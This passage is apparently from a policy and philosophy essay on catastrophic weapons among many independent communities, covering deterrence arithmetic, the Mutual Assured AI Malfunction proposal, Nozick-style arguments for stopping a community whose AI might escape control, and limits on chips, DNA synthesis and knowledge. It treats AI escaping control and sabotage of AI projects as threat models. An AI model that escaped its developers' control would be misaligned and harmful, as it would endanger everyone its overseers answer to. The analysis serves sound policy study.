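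AI could bring this scenario closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews worries that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defenses impenetrable. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. But Rendall et al. point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. It might also tempt a weaker state to automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation would make retaliation more certain, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

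### From one pair to half a million

During the Cold War, deterrence had to hold between one main pair of rivals. Among N communities there are N × (N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 communities have 45 and 1,000 have 499,500. Suppose deterrence within each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any year. Two communities then have a 0.1 percent chance of a failure within a century, and ten have a 4.4 percent chance. A thousand communities would have about five failures a year on average. Their risk over a century would fall to 1 percent only if each pair's yearly risk were about 1 in 5 billion.

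This overstates the danger in one respect, since most pairs have nothing to fight about. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and only a few of those are openly hostile. Alliances can also reduce the number of separate rivalries. But one hostile pair armed with contagious pathogens is enough to endanger everyone else, and each pair becomes harder to manage as the number of communities grows.

Attribution suffers most as the number of communities grows. When one of two rivals is attacked, the suspect is obvious, but when one of 1,000 communities is attacked, there are 999 suspects. Suppose investigators have a test that always implicates the guilty community and wrongly implicates an innocent one only 1 percent of the time. Among ten communities, with no other evidence, a community the test implicates has about a 93 percent chance of being guilty. Among 1,000, the test implicates about ten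 innocent communities along with the guilty one, so the chance falls to 9 percent. A pathogen attack is even harder to attribute, because it may look like a natural outbreak and may have spread for weeks before anyone notices. An attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, and a victim that retaliates against the wrong community starts a second war.

Mistakes also become more common. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American military analyst used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, but the military had already begun planning a response, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, it was preparing to intercept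 the ship by force. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, which seems a stretch, since boarding a ship is several steps from nuclear war. But most communities in a pluralist order would be far less able to check such a report than the United States, which has some of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world.

Extortion is a further problem. Bostrom includes extortionists among the people who would destroy cities in a world of "easy nukes". When two rivals are equally armed, each can answer a demand backed by a threat of destruction with the same threat. Among many communities, an extortionist can make demands anonymously or pick the victims with the most to lose. Any community that gives in shows the others that extortion works, while one that refuses has to hope the threat is a bluff.

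Finally, outsiders can set two communities against each other. A group that hates both might stage an attack on one and leave evidence pointing to the other. In an order of 1,000 communities, any of the other 998 might try this, as might any small group inside them. Rendall and his co-authors warn that advanced AI could enable large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties.

### People whom no threat reaches

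Even perfect attribution wouldn't deter the apocalyptic residual, because they have nothing left for a victim to threaten. Deterrence by denial might work a little better, since they care whether the attack succeeds, but it requires defenses that communities lack in this case.

The others could instead threaten to punish the attacker's home community. If every community knew it would be punished for an attack launched from its territory, it would have a strong reason to watch its own members. But the punishment would fall mostly on people who had no part in the attack. It would also give anyone who hated their own community an easy way to destroy it, by attacking a stronger one and provoking retaliation.

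Threats cannot deter accidents, because nobody decides to have one. The American Castle Bravo test poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with fallout that its planners had not expected. The threat of punishment may make laboratories more careful, but it also gives a community whose pathogen has escaped a reason to hide the leak, even though an early warning could save its neighbors.

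### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Threatening to punish an attack is useless if the attack leaves nobody able to carry out the threat. That could happen if one state gained sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes that states threaten a rival's AI project before it is finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

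The reasoning is that a state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use such power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the superintelligence. They therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and if every state expects this, none should start one.

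For the threat to work, states have to monitor one another's chips, computing power, data centers and leading scientists' work. They are mainly looking for an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The strategy also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks as capabilities that matter.

A state that sees a dangerous project responds in stages. It might begin with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or power supplies, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early stages give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose that states build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and negotiate inspections, so that nobody mistakes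 a consumer chatbot service for a bid for world power.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. MAIM avoids two of the usual conditions for deterrence. The threatened state doesn't need forces that can survive an attack, because it acts first. It also doesn't need to be identifiable as the saboteur, because a developer who expects sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out. But MAIM works only if outsiders can see the danger coming and stop it.

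### Seeing the danger and stopping it

Critics doubt that outsiders could detect a recursion. MIRI argues that AI systems improve across many skills at once, so a model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research. A state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, so any line drawn at automated research would fall partway through a gradual change. MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to secure inspections, but states would need inspections to know when to attack.

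Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test where the limit lies. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because the automation of a laboratory is harder to recognize than a national blackout. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

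AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is less confident. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that owed much to better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. A state might miss such a breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spying also creates suspicion, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the technology too. And if each side fears imminent sabotage by the other, each has a reason to act first, much as in "safe first strike".

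Stopping a project may be as hard as detecting it. Developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful, because the scheme only needs to hold for some years, until states can agree on better verification. They also argue that a state that hardens its data centers has less to spend on research.

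Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race, but warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain as a deterrent. The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that visible recursive self-improvement in AI might provoke the same resolve.

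In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China threatening and the United States leading in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that deterrence works. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, but Delaney is fairly sympathetic to the scheme and still thinks it will probably not work.

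Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rather reduce the fear that drives the scheme. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack or a rival's lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. This approach is closer to the logic of the missile submarine, since a state that can survive being second has less reason to attack whoever is first. But it works only if a lead is not decisive. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, sees some reason for hope because the United States and China are probably only months apart, though Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a gap of months into an unbeatable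 lead.

### Beyond a few great powers

Even if MAIM works between the United States and China, it would not work among 1,000 communities. Each would need spies, hackers and perhaps missiles, which few could afford. If every community watched every other, there would be 999,000 cases of one watching another. If each case carried a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a false alarm that led to an attack, two communities would suffer an unjustified attack about once in 5,000 years, while 1,000 communities would suffer about 100 a year. A larger group would also have more varied motives. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' models.

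A more basic obstacle is finding the targets. MAIM relies on frontier AI needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to hide easily. A downloaded model on a private computer or a small group growing a pathogen gives off no such signal. Hendrycks and his co-authors intend MAIM to deter rational states. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they propose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous chips, models and knowledge from them.

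Within its limits, the scheme is fairly compatible with pluralism, because it forbids one type of project and leaves a community's religion, economy and government alone. But a community too weak to threaten anyone would have to accept whatever restrictions the great powers set.

### Cheap weapons as protection for the weak

Weak communities might therefore prefer to have terrible weapons of their own. North Korea is poor, isolated and has powerful enemies, yet nobody has invaded it since it tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Libya agreed to give up its weapons program that same year, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its ruler. If a monastery or a commune could make a weapon as frightening as North Korea's, no larger neighbor would dare to conquer it. The weapon would also deter the common authority,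 which matters to anyone who fears that a body strong enough to protect every community could end up ruling them.

The historical cases do not clearly show that nuclear weapons deter invasion. Nobody invaded North Korea in the five decades before its first nuclear test either, because it had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. Building a weapon can also invite the attack it is meant to prevent, as Iran has found. A truly cheap weapon would reduce that risk, since a community might have it before anyone noticed.

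A more serious difficulty for a pluralist order is that the weapon protects rulers from their neighbors even if they violate their own people's rights. North Korea does not let its citizens leave freely, and its arsenal makes it very dangerous for anyone to force it to. Alexander's UniGov could hardly punish a community for holding members by force if that community could destroy all the others along with itself, so the weapons that secured each community's independence would also let its leaders abolish the right of exit.

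The protection also gets worse as more communities acquire it. Suppose an unarmed community has a 0.5 percent chance of being conquered in any year, a catastrophic weapon removes that risk, and each armed community has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing devastation, whether by design or by accident. If ten communities arm themselves, they add only 0.01 percent a year to everyone's risk, so the ten are much safer than before. If 1,000 do, they add about 1 percent a year. Each then faces a risk of devastation twice as large as the risk of conquest it removed, and devastation is usually worse because a conquered people may one day regain its freedom.

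Yet each community had a reason to arm. Arming cuts its own danger by half a percentage point and adds only a thousandth of a point to everyone else's. Disarming alone would be just as unattractive, because the other 999 weapons would remain. This has the structure of Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, in which many small and sensible choices add up to disaster.

Contagious weapons make poor deterrents. A community that released a pathogen in revenge would probably kill its own members too, so an invader might not believe the threat. To make the threat believable, leaders would have to seem reckless or hand the decision to a machine, and either would make an unnecessary catastrophe more likely.

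North Korea's bomb needs reactors, enrichment plants and thousands of workers, which help the government keep control of it. A weapon cheap enough for a village to make has no such safeguard. If the village can make one, a few of the villagers will soon be able to as well, and the threats that deter other villages will not stop a villager who wants everyone dead.

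## Whether the rules allow a community to be stopped before it attacks

When no defense can block a weapon and no threat can deter the people who have it, the only protection left is to stop them before they act. A rule-based pluralist order may have no right to do that. Its rules are side-constraints, which forbid force against people who have harmed nobody, and someone planning an attack has harmed nobody yet. The answer may differ between cases like these:

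- One community stores a contagious pathogen that could kill billions of people. It uses the samples for vaccine research and vows never to release them.
- Another community is training an AI system that its own engineers give a 1 percent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.
- A third community refuses all inspections on grounds of privacy. Nobody outside knows whether it has anything dangerous.

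### Risk, fear and compensation

Nozick thinks of a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He admits that actions that only risk crossing it "pose serious problems" for a theory of natural rights. He considers forbidding any action whose expected harm (the probability of the harm times its size) exceeds some fixed amount. But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the tradition offers no minimum harm from which to derive that amount.

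People can forbid a risky action, allow it if the actor compensates anyone it harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk. Nozick accepts compensation for many ordinary risks, but not for acts that people would dread even if they knew they would be paid. A man who hears that someone may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if that happens, will still spend the month afraid. Nobody compensates people for fearing an assault that never comes, so the public has a reason to forbid assault altogether.

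Neither form of compensation works for a risk of killing everyone. Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to it, while alive, to a company that buys many such claims, but no company would survive to collect. Paying everyone in advance would be far too expensive. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At $1 million each, the community training the AI would owe $80 trillion, about 70 percent of annual world GDP. Nozick observes that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that allows it on condition of compensation in effect forbids it.

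### Arming and attacking

Nozick's passage on preemptive attack rules out using this reasoning to stop every community that could one day cause devastation. By the usual doctrine, country X may strike first if country Y is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once it is strong enough. X may not strike just because Y is growing stronger and might attack someday.

Nozick shows that a lower probability of war does not explain why X may not attack Y when Y is only growing stronger. He imagines that Y has begun a countdown to using a new device that may conquer X or may do nothing. Nozick would allow X to act in self-defense even if the chance of harm were only 2.5 percent. But X may not attack a country that is merely arming, even if neutral experts put the chance of war at the same figure.

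The two cases differ in whether the harm still depends on a choice. Y has nothing left to decide once the countdown has begun, whereas a country that is arming has not yet decided on war. Under Nozick's principle, others may not prohibit an act that is "harmless without a further major decision to commit wrong". The test is whether the act would be dangerous even if the people involved would never choose to commit the later wrong. If it would not, others may not prohibit it unless it is a planned step toward that wrong.

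Nozick acknowledges that, under this principle, X may be too weak to resist by the time Y decides to attack. He replies that it is "not absurd" to make X wait if Y has good reasons for arming and has not committed itself to aggression. He gives no deeper theory of why the distinction matters, because he needs it only to show that a dominant protection agency may not ban its competitors. X might lose a war by waiting, but if the weapon is catastrophic, there might be nobody left to respond.

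### The test applied to the three communities

If the community with the pathogen never decides to release it, only an accident or a theft can cause harm. Under Nozick's test, its neighbors may count the risk of an accident against it, because a leak requires no further wrong decision, but they may not count the risk that its leaders will change their minds. Suppose that each year the chance of a leak is 1 in a million and the chance that a future leader releases the pathogen on purpose is 1 in 1,000. The test then leaves out 99.9 percent of the danger. It also has the odd result that better containment strengthens a community's right to keep a weapon its leaders might use.

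The risk of theft is harder to judge because someone else would make the decision to do wrong. Nozick says his principle would protect a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since this does no harm unless a reader decides to rob a bank. By that standard, a community would be allowed to publish the pathogen's genetic sequence. Nozick leaves open whether others may forbid acts that serve only to help wrongdoers, but publishing a sequence is not such an act, because scientists have legitimate uses for it.

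The neighbors have a much stronger case against the community training the AI. The system could escape even if everyone in the community were determined to prevent it, so the danger is more like the countdown than the arms buildup. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone is lower than the 2.5 percent chance of war in Nozick's example, but the harm would be far greater. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of humanity, so a 2.5 percent chance of another war that deadly is an expected loss of 0.075 percent of the population. The expected loss from the AI is 1 percent, about 13 times as much.

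Nozick asks whether the push toward harm is already out of the hands of the people who started it. It would be in this case, so by this test the community could not excuse itself by replying that escaping would be the AI's decision. Nozick also thinks preventive restraint may be legitimate for people whom others regard "merely as mechanisms now set into operation", a description that fits an AI better than it fits any human being.

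The neighbors may still have to wait before intervening. Buying chips and hiring engineers count as arming, because they are harmless unless the community goes on to do something dangerous with them. If the AI could escape during training, starting the training run is the dangerous act. If it could escape only after its release, the neighbors may have no right to intervene until the community is about to release it.

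Under the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage their rivals' bids for superintelligence, for fear that a rival could lose control of the AI or use it to dominate others. Nozick's test permits sabotage for the first reason but not for the second alone, because the rival has not yet decided to dominate anyone.

Whether the neighbors may stop the community before it attacks depends on how good the 1 percent estimate is. Nozick applies a principle about evidence to private punishment. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds, he may not do it until he has checked, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds. A community that knows an uncontrolled AI would kill its neighbors would therefore have to establish that it can control the system before training it. Before using force, the neighbors would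 have to establish just as carefully that the danger is real.

Nozick also limits how much force defenders may use. The limit rises with the harm they face, so it restrains them little when they face devastation. But they may never use more force than they need, so if cutting off the electricity would stop a training run, they may not bomb the data center. Nozick does not settle whether defenders may knowingly injure innocent bystanders, who might be most of the victims in an attack on a community.

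The neighbors have the weakest case against the community that refuses inspection. The refusal itself harms nobody, whatever is inside. Nozick holds that a person accused of a crime "need not participate" in the trial, because nobody has yet established his guilt. However, he also lets a protection agency stop outsiders from using a method of justice on its clients when there is too little information to tell whether the method is reliable. Perhaps neighbors could likewise use force when they have too little information to tell whether a laboratory is safe. But the court is about to act against the agency's client, while the closed community may not be doing anything to its neighbors.

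### Paying for preventive restraint

Nozick returns to the subject when he discusses preventive restraint, which is any limit on people meant to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights, such as gun control or jailing someone who seems likely to commit a crime. He rules out such limits when the feared harm depends on decisions that people have not yet made. He does not object to them simply because they come before any harm, since every legal system that forbids private revenge is partly preventive.

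Where restraint is permissible, the people who gain security from it must compensate those it disadvantages. Nozick suggests that to detain dangerous people fairly, the public might have to build them a fenced resort with hotels and recreational facilities. If outsiders tried to get in, that would show the compensation was more than enough. He expects the cost to discourage restraint and concludes that there is "little, if any, scope" for using it legitimately.

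Some people have no claim to compensation. Nobody owes a man anything for preventing him from playing Russian roulette on his neighbors. A ​neighborhood also owes a factory owner nothing for forbidding an unusually dangerous process if he has other ways to earn a living. But driving is a normal part of life, so a society that forbids an epileptic to drive should help pay for taxis.

By this reasoning, if no community may train the most powerful AI systems, none is owed compensation. But if great powers continue to train theirs while forbidding a small community to do so because its precautions are worse, that community is in the same position as the epileptic. The great powers would owe it something in return, such as access to their systems. This would make prevention more compatible with pluralism, because great powers could no longer restrict weaker communities without compensating them.

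### Aggression and catastrophe

Other libertarians think Nozick allows too much force. In 1977, the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard warned that once people may use force against risky activities, "the sky is the limit", because fear of a risk could then justify any tyranny. The philosopher Jared Warren takes up this objection in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*.

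Warren sees a difference in kind between beginning to violate someone's rights and making a violation more likely. A robber who tries to enter a house has begun a violation, but known robbers who meet for pizza have not. He particularly objects to letting people use force just because they don't know how large a risk is. Outsiders are in that position when a community refuses inspection.

He would rely instead on the ordinary idea of an aggressive action, which gives the victim a right of self-defense without anyone having to calculate probabilities. But he concedes that this would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training an AI that might escape is a dangerous experiment, so it is the kind of case that Nozick's proposal handles best and his handles worst.

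Warren also asks whether people may violate side-constraints to prevent a catastrophe, a question Nozick hoped to avoid. Warren imagines a Professor Evil whose invention, once built, could wipe out everything that exists as soon as he pressed a button. Under Nozick's test, others would have to let the professor build it if he had not yet decided to press the button, which is very hard to accept. Some natural-rights theorists make an exception for imminent catastrophe, and others refuse. Warren thinks people may kill a mad scientist to save the world, since the scientist is an aggressor, but may not torture an innocent child because Martian blackmailers demand it.

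An exception for imminent catastrophe would be of limited help. A stored pathogen is not an imminent danger until someone decides to release it, and by then there may be only minutes to act. If "imminent" came to mean "possible at any time", the exception would permanently cover every dangerous laboratory, and the side-constraint would protect very little.

### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Another approach is to judge the weapon instead of predicting what its owner will decide. Rothbard (1963) argued in *War, Peace, and the State* that people can aim a bow or a rifle at criminals alone, but not a nuclear bomb. Using the bomb would kill innocent people along with any aggressors, so he considered its use, and even the threat of its use, a crime that nothing could justify. He rejected the old saying that the will to use weapons matters and the weapons themselves do not. He counted germ warfare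 among the modern weapons of mass murder.

According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian research organization, Rothbard supported nuclear disarmament for many years while strongly defending the right to own defensive weapons. The institute's *The Justice and Prudence of War* (2006) describes libertarian views ranging from that of Leonard Peikoff, who defends using nuclear weapons against civilian targets, to that of Robert LeFevre, who rejected all violence, even in self-defense.

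For the economist Walter Block, the answer depends on geography. A bomb that would inevitably kill bystanders in a crowded country might be legitimate for someone who lived far enough out in space to use it against an attacker alone. A contagious pathogen would not be legitimate anywhere on Earth, because infected people would spread it wherever they went.

Rothbard's argument therefore gives the neighbors a case against the stored pathogen that Nozick's test does not. But it doesn't cover a community that sincerely vows never to release its pathogen, since that community is neither using it nor threatening to. To cover this case, one could argue that nobody has a right to keep a weapon with no rightful use, because it endangers everyone for no good reason. This works well against large stockpiles and strains made deadlier for use as weapons, but is less convincing against a few samples that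 scientists need to develop a vaccine.

The argument is little help against the community training the AI, because an AI isn't indiscriminate by nature. Its owners can direct it at harmless tasks for as long as they control it, and the danger is that they will lose control.

### Delinquent states and harm across borders

Bostrom argues against allowing a community to refuse inspection. He imagines a biological technology so powerful that one malicious person could cause a pandemic that kills billions. He thinks it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack a nearly perfect means of stopping such a person. A state that refused to adopt the necessary safeguards, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even if its government is admirable in other respects, to a failed state that becomes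 a haven for pirates and terrorists.

On this view, a state can wrong its neighbors without intending harm, by leaving them exposed to people it fails to control. The wrong is more serious the more such people live there. At Bostrom's rate of one would-be destroyer per million people, a monastery of 50 has a 0.005 percent chance of housing one, while a country of 10 million would have ten on average.

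Being small is not enough to excuse a community from inspections, because the right of exit lets dangerous people move there. If 1 percent of the world's 8,000 would-be destroyers settled in the one place without inspections, it would have 80 of them. A monastery that seldom accepts newcomers therefore has a better claim to privacy than an open city.

Bostrom's argument applies only if such a technology exists and nothing less intrusive would control it. He says only that other states would have "ground for complaint", which is weaker than a right to use force. But he expects effective global governance to help with states that hold out. Someone who believes in side-constraints will object that most people who would lose their privacy are innocent. A compromise would let each community choose its own safeguards if it could show its neighbors that they work. How much privacy people would then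 lose depends on what inspectors need to see.

Alexander's UniGov is allowed to stop emissions that threaten to destroy other communities, and this power might cover some of these cases. Emissions do harm without any further wrong decision, and so would an AI that escaped during training. If imposing a risk on others counts as a cross-border harm, UniGov could stop the training run on similar grounds. The power fits the stored pathogen less well, because nothing leaves the building unless something goes wrong, and it does not fit a refusal of inspection at all.

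Enforcement failures also do less harm with carbon emissions. Bostrom points out that authorities can hold polluters accountable afterward, and that it is acceptable if a few escape notice. With a pathogen that could kill billions, even one violation might be intolerable.

### Where to draw the line

Rothbard's objection applies to all these proposals. Almost every activity carries some risk to others, so an authority that may forbid risks could forbid nearly anything. It therefore needs a threshold for how probable harm must be before it may act. A threshold of zero would close every biology laboratory, and Nozick warns that any threshold between zero and one will look arbitrary.

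Bostrom mentions that a frightened society might imprison anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. Of the prisoners right at that threshold, 99 in 100 would be innocent. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support such a policy after losing a few great cities. Yet a 1 percent threshold is far too lenient to prevent devastation. If 1,000 communities each had just under a 1 percent chance of causing devastation in a given year, it would be almost certain to happen within that year. Keeping them fairly safe for a century would require a limit of about 1 in 10 million per community per year, which is too small for anyone to measure.

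Another possibility is to allow risks as large as those people already accept. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another, since everyone gains the freedom to pursue their own ends. Road accidents kill about 1 in 8,000 Americans a year. If people accepted the same risk of dying in a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, they would be accepting about a 1 in 1,200 chance of such a disaster each year, or 8 percent over a century.

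But the two risks are not equivalent. Society survives a year of road deaths and can then change its traffic laws. Most drivers also accept from others the same kind of risk they impose, whereas a community that trains a dangerous AI exposes billions of people to a risk they will never impose on it. Fried's argument supports leaving ordinary activities alone, but it is a poor defense of the AI project.

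A limit on total risk would address activities that are each safe enough alone but dangerous in combination. Nozick suggests that people engaged in a risky activity could distribute a fixed number of rights to continue it, perhaps at random, and perhaps let the holders sell them. If the limit for the whole order were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would allow 100 laboratories with a yearly risk of 1 in a million each. A single training run with a 1 percent risk would use up 100 years of the limit. Nozick recognizes that each participant would gain by staying out of the agreement while the others limited themselves, and he denies that any private group has the right to choose who must stop. The scheme would therefore need a common authority, and its limits would be only as reliable as the risk estimates used to apply them.

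The best reply to Rothbard may be to consider how bad an activity's worst outcome could be before considering how likely that outcome is. Few activities could plausibly devastate civilization. They include making contagious pathogens deadlier, building mirror bacteria and training the most powerful AI systems, but not practicing a religion or abolishing private property. Singling out these activities has a basis in Nozick's own theory, because he tolerates many risks on the grounds that the people who impose them can compensate their victims, which nobody could do after such devastation.

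Warren doubts that such exceptions stay small, and officials could claim that an unpopular sect might one day destroy the world. That claim would fail Nozick's test, because a belief leads to devastation only if someone later decides to act on it. But the test would also protect the stored pathogen, so an authority that wanted to ban such weapons would sometimes have to set the test aside. The authority could limit the damage to freedom by forbidding only specific things, such as a particular strain or a training run above a certain size, and never a belief or a way of life.

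## Limits on chips, materials and knowledge

An authority that may forbid only specific things must be able to find and count those things. Prevention by denial means controlling an input that a weapon requires. The authority then doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions, because a community that can't get enriched uranium can't build a uranium bomb.

The best input to control is scarce, so only a few suppliers need watching. It is also visible, so outsiders notice when someone makes or collects it, and hard to replace, so attackers have no other way to build the weapon.

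| Input | Scarce? | Visible? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, few states can make it | Yes, enrichment takes large plants | Yes, the main substitute is plutonium, which is also hard to make |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, one company makes nearly all of them | In thousands, but not in tens | Less so each year |
| Synthetic DNA | Partly, since laboratories can buy their own machines | Mainly to the company that fills the order | Partly |
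| Published knowledge | No, copying is free | No | No, others can rediscover it |

Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for the small number of nuclear states. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, and the supply chain supports the comparison. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips. TSMC depends on three makers of specialized memory and on ASML, the Dutch company that alone builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. But the five largest designers had already shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The number of chips a task requires also keeps falling, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb.

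### Szilard's dilemma

Knowledge is harder to control than chips or materials, partly because trying to suppress an idea can spread it. Szilard faced this problem when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Other physicists would see no need to stop publishing unless he explained the danger, but explaining it would give the idea to the people most able to develop it.

Szilard persuaded some colleagues to keep quiet. He and Einstein then warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. Their warning, along with some prompting from Britain, helped persuade the US government to launch the Manhattan Project, the first successful effort to build one. Soviet spies stole information from the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. Bostrom notes that the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two even without spies.

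Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. If 100 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting one year and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five. Some would leak it out of carelessness or to impress a colleague, and others because they believed publication would do more good than harm.

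The dilemma is milder while a weapon is still hard to make. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria could do so openly because nobody would be able to make them for at least a decade. The dilemma is worst when the weapon is so simple that describing the danger reveals most of how to make it. An authority would then have to ban research without explaining why, and communities could not tell a necessary ban from an abuse of power.

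### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence can order the DNA from a company. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious requests. Bostrom suggested going further by having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy a synthesis machine. He also suggested background checks for staff in some laboratories and licenses for amateur biologists.

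Actual rules have been weaker. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework that would require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. A rule tied to federal funding leaves out privately funded customers, foreign companies that sell to them without screening, and laboratories with their own DNA synthesis machines. A screening list of known pathogens also can't include a newly designed one.

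Screening is therefore most useful against people with limited skills who want a well-known virus. It is still valuable because AI coaching might enlarge this group the most. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies also detect and refuse dangerous requests.

### How a limit on chips decays

A limit on chips weakens as developers learn to do more with each one. If the number of chips needed for a task falls by a factor of r every year, then:

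years until the lower number is enough = ln(chips needed now / lower number)/ln(r)

Suppose a task needs 10,000 chips today. If better algorithms cut the computing it needs by a factor of three every year, 10 chips will be enough after about 6.3 years. If chips also become 1.4 times as fast every year, the number needed falls by a factor of 4.2 every year, and 10 will be enough after about 4.8 years.

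These rates are illustrative. The threefold figure comes from models released up to 2023, and several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests of AI ability into one scale and estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) predicts a fall of about twentyfold over the following year for developers catching up with abilities that others have already reached.

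Hardware is also improving faster than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that each year since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. The speed of each chip matters more for a limit on the number of chips, and that speed has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The table shows how long it would take for 10 chips to do the work of 10,000.

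| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years, with today's chips | Years, with chips improving 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.8 | 1.6 |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the limit lasts about half as long as in the illustration. It also becomes harder to see who is breaking the limit as the number of chips needed falls, because fewer chips use less power. Ten thousand chips draw about 10 megawatts, as much as a small town, while ten draw about as much as a few electric heaters.

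The decay may be slower for small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains depend on large-scale training. In its experiments, an older type of model needed about 6 times as much computing as a modern type at a very small scale, and 26 times as much at a scale 30 times larger. A group with ten chips might therefore benefit much less from new methods than a company with 10,000.

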